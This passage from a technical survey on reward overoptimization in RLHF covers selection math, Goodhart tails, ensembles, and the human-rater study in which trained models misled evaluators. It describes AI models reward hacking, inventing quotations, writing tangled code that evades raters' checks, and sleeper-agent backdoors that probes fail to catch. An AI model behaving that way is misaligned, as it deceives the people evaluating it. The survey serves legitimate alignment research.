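- The covariance, taken over the starting model's own answers, is positive if answers with a high $g$ tend to get high weights.
- $Z_x$ is the average weight. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

This follows because the new average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$, and subtracting the old average $\mathbb{E}[g]$ leaves the covariance of $g$ with the weight $e^{\beta r}$, divided by the average weight.

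We can check this with the strong model from the table. Correct answers and hidden errors have a weight of 4 and plain errors have a weight of 1, so the average weight is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.8$. With $g$ equal to 1 for hidden errors and 0 otherwise, the covariance is $0.1 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 2.8 = 0.12$. Dividing by 2.8 gives 0.043, which matches the rise in the share of hidden errors from 10% to 14.3%.

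When $g$ is a yes-or-no feature, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of answers with and without the feature, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of those two groups. The difference $m_1 - m_0$ sets the direction of the change. The product $p_1 p_0$ measures how much variety there is to select from. It is 0.25 when the model shows the feature half the time, about 0.01 when it does so 1% of the time, and zero when it always or never does. For this reason, the shares in the table have to describe answers to a single prompt. If a model got half of its questions right every time and the other half wrong in the same way every time, reweighting its answers would change nothing.

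With very weak optimization, the weight $e^{\beta r}$ is roughly $1 + \beta r$, so the direction depends on which group has the higher average reward. With stronger optimization, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the direction. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which answers that agree with the user always earn a reward of 1, while answers that correct the user usually earn 0 but occasionally earn much more. Suppose 1% of the corrections earn 5, and the starting model agrees half the time. At $\beta = 1$, agreement rises slightly, to 52%. At $\beta = 2$, it falls to 3%. A trend early in training may therefore reverse later, even if the reward never changes and selection is the only process.

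Best-of-$n$ has an identity of its own:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = n\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; U^{\,n-1}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the fraction of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than the given answer. Assuming no ties, an answer wins if the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, which has probability $U^{n-1}$. We multiply by $n$ because any of the $n$ draws could be the winner. In best-of-10, an answer at the median becomes about 0.02 times as likely as under the starting model, one at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and one at the very top 10 times as likely.

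Best-of-$n$ selection can make no kind of answer more than $n$ times as common. If the starting model fabricates court rulings in one answer out of 10,000, the best of 100 will contain them at most 1% of the time, however highly raters score them. KL-regularized training has no such fixed limit, because raising $\beta$ can make its exponential weights arbitrarily unequal.

The two methods nevertheless agree closely in the normal example from the start of this section, where KL-regularized training to a distance of $d$ nats produces a gap of $\sqrt{d}$. Choosing the best of ten answers gives a distance of 1.4 nats from the starting model and a gap of 1.09, compared with 1.18 for KL-regularized training to the same distance. For the best of 100, at 3.6 nats, the gap is 1.77, compared with 1.90. Gao and colleagues found that their training scores also rose roughly in proportion to the square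 root of KL. They suggest measuring regressional Goodhart as the difference between the slope of this rise and the linear part of the rise in the gold score.

One might hope to skip the reweighting and calculate the largest possible gap from the KL divergence. Wahi gives a bound of this kind:

$$|\text{growth of the gap}| \le W\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$$

where $W$ is the width of the range that the error in the score can take. An answer's chance of approval minus its correctness can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so $W$ is 2. At 0.02 nats, the gap can grow by at most 20 percentage points. At 0.64 nats, the distance of best-of-4, the bound is already 113 points and says almost nothing. It also covers every policy at that distance, however the policy got there, so it cannot isolate the part due to selection.

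### A selection-only baseline

The covariance identities offer a better way to isolate that part, because everything on their right-hand side comes from the starting model. For each prompt, researchers can draw many answers from the starting model and score them with the same reward that training used. Fresh raters then judge the answers, and researchers check their correctness against an independent standard. The averages of these verdicts, weighted by $e^{\beta r}$, give the approval and correctness that selection alone would have produced. Comparing this selection-only baseline with the trained policy can then show whether training did something more.

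The gap is the average of $g$ when $g$ is an answer's chance of approval minus its correctness. In the strong model, $g$ is −0.2 for correct answers, 0.2 for plain errors and 0.8 for hidden ones. Its unweighted average is 0.06, and its weighted average is 0, as in the table. The false positive rate is a ratio of two weighted averages, the share of answers that are both wrong and approved divided by the share that are wrong. The same method works for length, flattery, invented citations or any other behavior identifiable in an answer.

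Having people rate hundreds of answers per prompt would be expensive. Best-of-$n$ is a cheaper baseline because the reward model scores all $n$ answers and people judge only the top one. It measures something slightly different, because it ranks answers by reward regardless of how far apart the rewards are.

The most reasonable way to set the amount of selection seems to be choosing $\beta$ or $n$ so that the baseline has the same average training score as the trained policy. Matching the policy's KL divergence instead would be a mistake, because KL is a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ looked much more alike at equal training scores than at equal KL, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the training score and the gold score, then reached a higher peak on the gold score.

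A harder problem is that strong reweighting relies on very few answers. In the normal example, $n$ answers reweighted to a distance of $d$ nats are only as informative as $ne^{-2d}$ unweighted answers. A sample of 1,000 is equivalent to about 135 unweighted answers at 1 nat, and to between two and three at 3 nats, where the estimate depends almost entirely on which heavily weighted answers happened to turn up. Behavior that the starting model shows once in a million answers will usually be missing from the sample, although the exact formula includes it. A practical baseline therefore covers only what the starting model writes reasonably often.

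The formula also treats each prompt separately, but training a neural network on one prompt can change its answers to others. If training rewards a confident tone on history questions, the policy may become more confident about medicine too, even where the starting model's confident medical answers would have earned no extra reward. Real policies can therefore depart from the baseline without any sensitivity to the rater.

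### How often rewards favor agreement

The identities don't determine how often the reward favors a bad behavior in practice. Shapira and colleagues trace this to the raters' comparisons. For each pair in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, they convert the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds. With enough data and a reward model that fits raters' preferences exactly, the average of these log-odds equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting.

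The average log-odds can differ in sign from the majority preference. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Raters prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, because the 10% that almost always lose lower the average more than the other 90% raise it. How often raters prefer agreement is therefore not enough to predict whether a reward model will encourage it.

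Shapira and colleagues measured the reward directly on factual questions. In one version, they added a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

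These percentages may partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user probably also made the answers warmer and less hedged, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. Crowdworkers are less likely to notice errors in assertive prose, so a reward model that imitates them might favor that tone whether or not the answer agrees with the user. Because the answers were split evenly between agreeing and correcting, the percentages also don't show the effect of $p_1 p_0$. If a model would almost never agree with a particular false belief, selection at moderate strength would increase its agreement only slightly, even if the reward favors agreement.

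Shapira and colleagues then divided the prompts according to which group of answers had the higher average reward, and applied best-of-$n$ to a different model's answers. As the theory predicts, sycophancy increased with $n$ on prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased where it favored correction. Reward differences measured on one model's answers therefore predicted the direction of change for another's. A checkpoint that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting model. But this comparison shows only the direction of the change. We can't tell whether selection accounts for the whole increase without knowing how large an increase reweighting would predict for that checkpoint.

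### The agreement penalty

If selection amplifies a behavior by a known amount, developers can in principle subtract just enough reward to cancel the effect. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction. On prompts that contain a false belief, it subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees:

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

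If agreeing answers have a lower average weight than correcting ones, the penalty is zero, because training would reduce agreement without it. Otherwise, the penalty equalizes the two average weights, which keeps agreement at its original rate. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model.

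Shapira and colleagues call their analysis of this correction theoretical and have not tested it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The penalty requires a program that reliably recognizes agreement, even when it is only implied, and a policy trained against that program may find answers the program misclassifies. Penalizing hidden errors would be harder, because developers would need to detect the same errors that their raters miss.

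Suppose they could do it anyway. In the strong model, hidden errors have an average weight of 4 and all other answers an average of 2.67. The ratio is 1.5, so at $\beta = 1$ the penalty is $\log 1.5$, or 0.41. After training with this penalty, 75% of answers are correct, 15% are plain errors and 10% are hidden errors, the same share of hidden errors as at the start. The weak model needs a larger penalty, 1.10, and ends with 30% correct answers, 60% plain errors and 10% hidden errors. The weak model's gap shrinks from 22 points to 14 instead of growing to 25. The false positive rate still rises, from 32% to 44% in the strong model and from 27% to 29% in the weak one, because training still removes the plain errors that raters would have caught.

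## When does more optimization make correctness fall?

Selection raised correctness in both the strong and the weak model above, even where it widened the gap. It lowers correctness when wrong answers have a higher average weight than right ones, which may happen only once optimization is strong. Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt are right and get a reward of 1. Of the wrong answers, 90% get 0, and the other 10% contain many invented quotations and get 2. Under the exponential weights of KL-regularized training, correctness rises from 50% to 62% at $\beta = 1$, then falls to 54% at $\beta = 2$ and 33% at $\beta = 3$. Correctness rises at first because weak optimization mainly removes the plain errors, then falls because stronger optimization mainly promotes the invented quotations.

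This fall is a case of extremal Goodhart. A reward model learns from a sample of ordinary answers how an answer's features relate to its rating. Only 5% of the answers in the sample here contain invented quotations, so a reward model could score all of them wrongly and still predict ratings well. After optimization at $\beta = 3$, nearly two-thirds of the policy's answers contain invented quotations, and a higher reward now usually means a wrong answer. Independent normal errors, like those in the earlier best-of-ten example, cannot cause such a fall.

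### A large model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues replaced raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

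Two formulas describe the gold score $R$, measured from the starting policy's average. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$,

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early rise and $\beta$ the later decline. This $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the optimization strength above. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero, its starting level, at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

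Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small KL. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a stricter test, because they chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then used it to predict results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

They attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal Goodhart and use the $\alpha$ term, the linear part of the rise, to measure regressional Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which they interpret as greater robustness to unfamiliar answers, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ hardly changed. This interpretation is reasonable, but the fitted coefficient alone doesn't establish the cause. They also consider collecting fresh comparisons and training a new proxy at each of $k$ stages. They calculate that this would raise the final gold score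 by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ and leave the regressional part unchanged, if the coefficients stayed constant and the distances $d$ added up.

A falling gold score doesn't require anything beyond selection, since best-of-n produces one too.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored the correct one, "A sponge", highest, and its gold score was 0.48. The top answer of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 described a pothole, which is wrong, but its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

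These curves compare the scores of two models and do not measure people's mistakes about what is true. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation, noting that labelers may choose options that only appear to match what they want. Correctness might fall before the gold score does, after it, or not at all.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can score reliably. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between the two. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

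*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines mathematically whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results despite errors in the reward. The answer depends on how common very large errors are and whether they are independent of quality.

### Why tails matter

Kwa and colleagues also treat the reward as true quality plus error, but they allow distributions other than the normal. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed because the probability of exceeding $t$ is proportional to a fixed negative power of $t$.

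Suppose error and quality are independent and we keep only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently light tail, raising the threshold raises the average quality of these answers, and if quality is unbounded, so is this increase. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality, almost every extreme reward comes from a very large error. A high reward is then almost no evidence of quality, so average quality returns to its level before selection as the threshold rises.

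A KL penalty doesn't rule this out. Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, so that one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 15 points while moving only 0.15 nats from the starting model. If it instead gives answers with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 answers, it gains the same 15 points while moving only about 0.002 nats. Average quality barely changes because nearly all its answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

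Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but they doubt that ordinary training would usually find them. No such policy exists if the reward is bounded. An answer's chance of approval can't exceed 100%, so heavy tails are a risk for reward model scores but not for approval itself.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts by a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could exploit at low KL divergence. Producing the best string 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of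 possible strings, so heavier tails may exist.

If errors are light-tailed, independence would imply that Gao and colleagues' gold score should never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on quality, although they allow that the reward models in that experiment may have had heavier tails. One of their examples shows how little dependence it takes. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get a rating error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are rated perfectly. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet answers rated above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, those rated above 2 average 0.57, and those rated above 3 average 0.34, because the very highest ratings go mostly to mediocre answers that got lucky. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average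 as 0. It should be 1, but either way quality stops growing with the rating.)

### Benign, weak and strong

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign case and drops the assumption that the measure's error is independent of the goal.

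| Case | The goal under ever stronger selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Keeps rising, although ratings carry less and less information among the top-rated answers | Normal goal, normal error of smaller variance |
| Weak | Stays below a ceiling short of its maximum | Exponential goal, independent Pareto error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Same goal and error, but the largest errors go with the worst answers |

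The weak and strong examples can have exactly the same distributions of quality and error, so nobody could distinguish them by studying the distribution of errors alone. Let quality be exponential with an average of 1, and let the probability of an error above $t$ be $1/t^2$. If quality and error are independent, answers rated above 20 have an average quality of about 1.1, hardly better than unselected answers. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's version, low-quality answers tend to receive larger errors, and answers rated above 20 have an average quality of about 0.0025.

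A heavier tail isn't always worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong example, quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a large error then requires an even worse answer. The example with invented quotations is also strong, since correctness falls toward zero as optimization increases, even though no reward exceeds 2. Tails determine the outcome when errors are independent of quality, but when errors depend on quality, we need to know which answers receive them.

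Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that the strong case is plausibly the default and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues did predict where the gold score would peak, but they had a gold score to fit. Developers who have only ratings can't predict where correctness will peak.

### How much the comparisons can support

More comparisons gave Gao and colleagues better gold scores and less overoptimization, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

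$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

They derive this from a simple selection problem. Imagine a pool of answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy can use the $M$ comparisons to choose among the answers relevant to a prompt, which make up a fraction $p$ of the pool. Its average gain over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most

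$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. It can do no better than pick the best of the compared answers, and the largest of $N$ normal draws is at most about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. If every answer is relevant ($p = 1$), 600 comparisons limit the gain to $3.8\sigma$ and 300,000 limit it to $5.2\sigma$, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in proportion to $\log(pM)$.

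The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Ten proxies of each size were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The outcome measured for each proxy was the highest gold score that best-of-n or exponential reweighting reached on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97.0–99.2% of the variation in these peaks ($R^2$).

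The theory predicts the same growth for noisy labels, but the pattern may take more comparisons to appear. Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the difference in gold reward, and this reversed about a third of them. The fit was slightly worse, with an $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.963.

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but it barely distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fits had $R^2$ values of 0.992 and 0.990, respectively. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better. The good fit also doesn't confirm the theory's normal distribution, since gold rewards were skewed on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues plotted.

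The experiment gives moderate support to a selection account. Both optimization methods only select among or reweight the starting model's answers, and their gains were close to those expected from choosing among draws from a normal distribution. Training a policy might produce larger gains. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

Their theory also explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it. The proxy in their proofs is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, so its predictions are right on average, and optimizing it harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The fall must come from the ways real reward models differ from this ideal estimate.

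Gao and colleagues also found that a trained policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If policies were searching for weaknesses in the proxy, we might expect the larger one to find more. They suggest that training may instead act like Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior, which would be a form of reweighting. However, they tested only two sizes, both small by current standards.

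### Ensembles and shared errors

If reward models make different mistakes, developers can train several and distrust answers that the models score differently. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some experiments, reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for how much the scores differed.

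With best-of-n, using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented the gold score from falling, with or without label noise. The plain average failed when labels were noisy, because one reward model with a large enough error can still raise the average. With reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced the fall but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. A KL penalty may therefore be more useful with an ensemble than alone.

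Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They trained reward models with different random seeds for the initial training on text (pretraining), the later training on ratings (fine-tuning), or both. The models were similarly accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about optimized answers. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose models shared their pretraining. On a summarization task, a larger model preferred best-of-n output to the starting model's output 90% of the time when the ensemble's pretraining seeds differed, 87% when only its fine-tuning seeds differed, and 85% with a single reward model.

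All the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. On a task that rewarded helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push answers so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Such errors can't be detected by checking whether the models disagree.

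Reward models can also share an error that came from their labels. If crowdworkers overlook mistakes in authoritative prose, five models trained on their comparisons will probably all favor that prose. An ensemble could then make the training score match human approval more closely without bringing either closer to correctness. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which doesn't test this because random errors largely average out over many comparisons.

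## What did the main experiment with human raters show?

In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues used about 150 hours of human judgment instead of a gold reward model like the one Gao and colleagues used. The ratings cover only the model before and after training, so they don't show how correctness changed in between. It could have risen and then fallen back, as in the example with invented quotations.

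### Two tasks and three training runs

In the reading task, the model receives a question about a passage and two possible answers, picks one and argues for it. QuALITY offers four choices per question, but Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the most popular wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. The policy was Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 531 examples of answers with arguments. In the programming task, the policy was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on about 2,100 correct programs. Wen and colleagues then trained these policies by reinforcement learning in three separate runs, each with its own reward:

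- **Reading, task-specific reward.** A reward model learned from 8,525 examples in which a person judged an answer and the argument for it. These people had no time limit.
- **Reading, general reward.** A reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt and choose between two models' responses.
- **Programming.** A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often.

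For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They kept 35 after a trial round, dropping those who did badly, especially those who accepted whatever argument the model produced. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students. Raters did not know which model had written an answer and never judged the same question twice. Reading raters had the full passage for their three minutes, and earned \$3 for a correct verdict and \$1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to look for errors. Programming raters could run the code on their own tests, and earned up to \$9 for a confident correct verdict but only \$2 for "unsure".

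Each comparison used 250 questions. Wen and colleagues chose 100 that both models answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 on which the models differed. They then reweighted the verdicts to represent the task as a whole. The false positive rates therefore come from about 100 questions per run.

### More approval, more mistakes

Correctness barely changed in any run. The table shows how the raters' verdicts changed. The evaluation error is the share of all answers, right and wrong, that raters misjudged.

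| Training run | Change in approval | Evaluation error, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters did poorly on the reading task even before the model's feedback training. This is unsurprising because Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, designed the questions to be hard to answer by skimming. People working under tight time limits answered only half of them correctly, while the human benchmark was 93.5%. After training with the task-specific reward, the raters' error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict.

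Both reading runs started from the same model, but its false positive rate was 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other. The two comparisons presumably used different questions, because the sampling depended on which questions the trained model got wrong. The exact size of each increase is therefore somewhat uncertain, but increases of 18 to 24 points are much larger than this 5.7-point difference.

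The published figures also allow a rough calculation of which mistakes became more common. The gap is wrongly approved answers minus wrongly rejected ones, and the evaluation error is their sum. If correctness stayed exactly constant, then

$$\Delta(\text{wrongly approved}) = \frac{\Delta\text{error} + \Delta\text{approval}}{2}, \qquad \Delta(\text{wrongly rejected}) = \frac{\Delta\text{error} - \Delta\text{approval}}{2}$$

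In programming, this gives about 14 more wrongly approved programs per 100 and no change in wrongly rejected ones. The selection examples with plain and hidden errors follow the same pattern. The general reward gives a similar result, with 8 more answers wrongly approved and 1 fewer wrongly rejected.

The results for the task-specific reward don't fit so well. Raters wrongly approved about 11 more answers per 100, but they also wrongly rejected about 5 more. If training had simply made every argument more convincing, they should have rejected fewer right answers. Perhaps some raters noticed an invented quotation and rejected an answer that was right anyway, or were more often unsure, which counts as disapproval. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether either explanation is correct.

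Wen and colleagues found evidence against two other explanations, that a few gullible raters produced the result and that raters put less effort into judging the trained model's answers. The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming (p = 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, the last from only ten people). Raters used the full three minutes for both models' arguments and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, averaging 558 seconds against 540.

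Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. After the model's feedback training, they more often marked wrong reading answers as correct with 100% confidence. In programming, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that the raters knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### What the convincing wrong answers looked like

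Both reading models invented evidence, but the starting model's quotations were sometimes nonsense or supported the other answer, and in one case it argued for choice A and then drifted into arguing for B. The trained model stuck to its choice. On a question about funding for open-access journals, it backed a wrong answer with an invented extract full of economic statistics, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. It also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which can mislead even a rater who looks them up.

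The trained programming model produced wrong programs that passed every test the raters wrote, usually three to five, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed 26.8% of the official tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%. But the starting model had put its error in a short, separate function, where the rater could easily find it. The trained model had written nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so the rater relied on their own tests, all of which the program passed. Across the whole sample, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions, more branching, and less of the code that raters checked first, such as lines that crash at the end of a list.

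Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to "predict and hack" the tests that people write. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and a program that passes two will often pass a few more, without the model needing to predict anything about the raters.

The unreadable code misled people, but training can't have rewarded it for that, because the reward came from running the program, not from reading its code. A tangled program earned exactly as much reward as a clear one that passed the same two tests. Tangled code may have become more common because it happened to pass easy tests more often, or because the policy drifted in ways that didn't affect the reward.

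### Training on correctness itself

To test whether reinforcement learning makes answers more misleading regardless of the reward, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with $R^*$, true correctness, as the reward. Raters then judged the answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the ordinary rewards.

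The extra false positives therefore depended on the flawed rewards. But this would be expected under both selection and targeting, because each needs a reward that favors convincing wrong answers. The comparison is also less clean in the reading task than in programming, because $R^*$ in the reading task scored only the choice, not the argument. Training with it therefore did not optimize the arguments, and raters often found them unconvincing and marked "unsure". A reward that judged the arguments accurately would have been a closer comparison for one that judged them badly.

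### The probes

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Earlier work had built one from a single pair of texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's gives a direction, and the probe scores new outputs by how far their activations lie along it.

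This method had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs when the prompt contained a trigger. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random bad output above a random good one, was 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues modified the probe, searched over settings and reported the best result. The modified probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on the model they had trained themselves.

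They conclude that methods tested on deliberately planted deception may fail on the kind that ordinary training produces. That warning is sound, but the probe's failure is weak evidence about what kind of policy they had. The policy may have had no internal distinction between honest and misleading answers for the probe to find. The probe could equally have missed a distinction that was there, since a direction derived from one question about helpfulness may be unrelated to errors in programs. The sleeper agent may also be unusually easy to detect, because its trigger divides its behavior into two sharply different modes.

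### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Lukas Fluri set out to build on this experiment during an internship in 2024 and found problems in the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published on the ICLR 2026 blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the set-up may explain much of the result. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they question whether this experiment shows how much this happens in a standard pipeline.

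Their first clue was that the policy hardly seemed to choose between the answers. When they reran the training with the general reward, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting checkpoint that Wen and colleagues released already answered B in 88.5% of cases, which its developers had not known.

The cause seems to be how the code shortened the stories. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, and the code cut them off at 482. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama-2 can take only 4,096 tokens, but the limit was less than an eighth of that. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples unanswerable from the shortened version. It was probably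 a fair judge, since it picked the right answer 95% and 92% of the time when given the full stories.

The reward models had even less information when they scored the policy's answers. They had the question, the two choices and the argument, but none of the story. They could not check quotations, and could judge which choice was right only from clues in the wording. An argument that sounded good could earn a high score whether or not the story supported it.

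### A partial repair

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward, which rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the policy and the reward model the full story and replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can read 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy had to reason before answering, instead of answering first and then justifying the answer.

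With all the changes in place, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original setting it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (A training curve in their appendix starts at 36% and ends at 70%. A score of 36% is well below chance, and probably reflects answers that ran out of space before reaching a choice, which they report were common early in training.)

The new prompts changed the order of reasoning and answer, but they also describe a checker that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, and they tell the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. A reward model with the whole story and marked quotations is in a much better position to judge answers than a person with three minutes. The repaired run therefore shows that a well-informed judge can teach the policy to read, but not whether a policy that has the full story would still learn to mislead rushed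 raters.

An ablation, a run that removes one part of a change to see what it contributed, makes the result harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and removed the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, as one would expect, but reward hacking, which they define as the reward rising while correctness falls, did not return.

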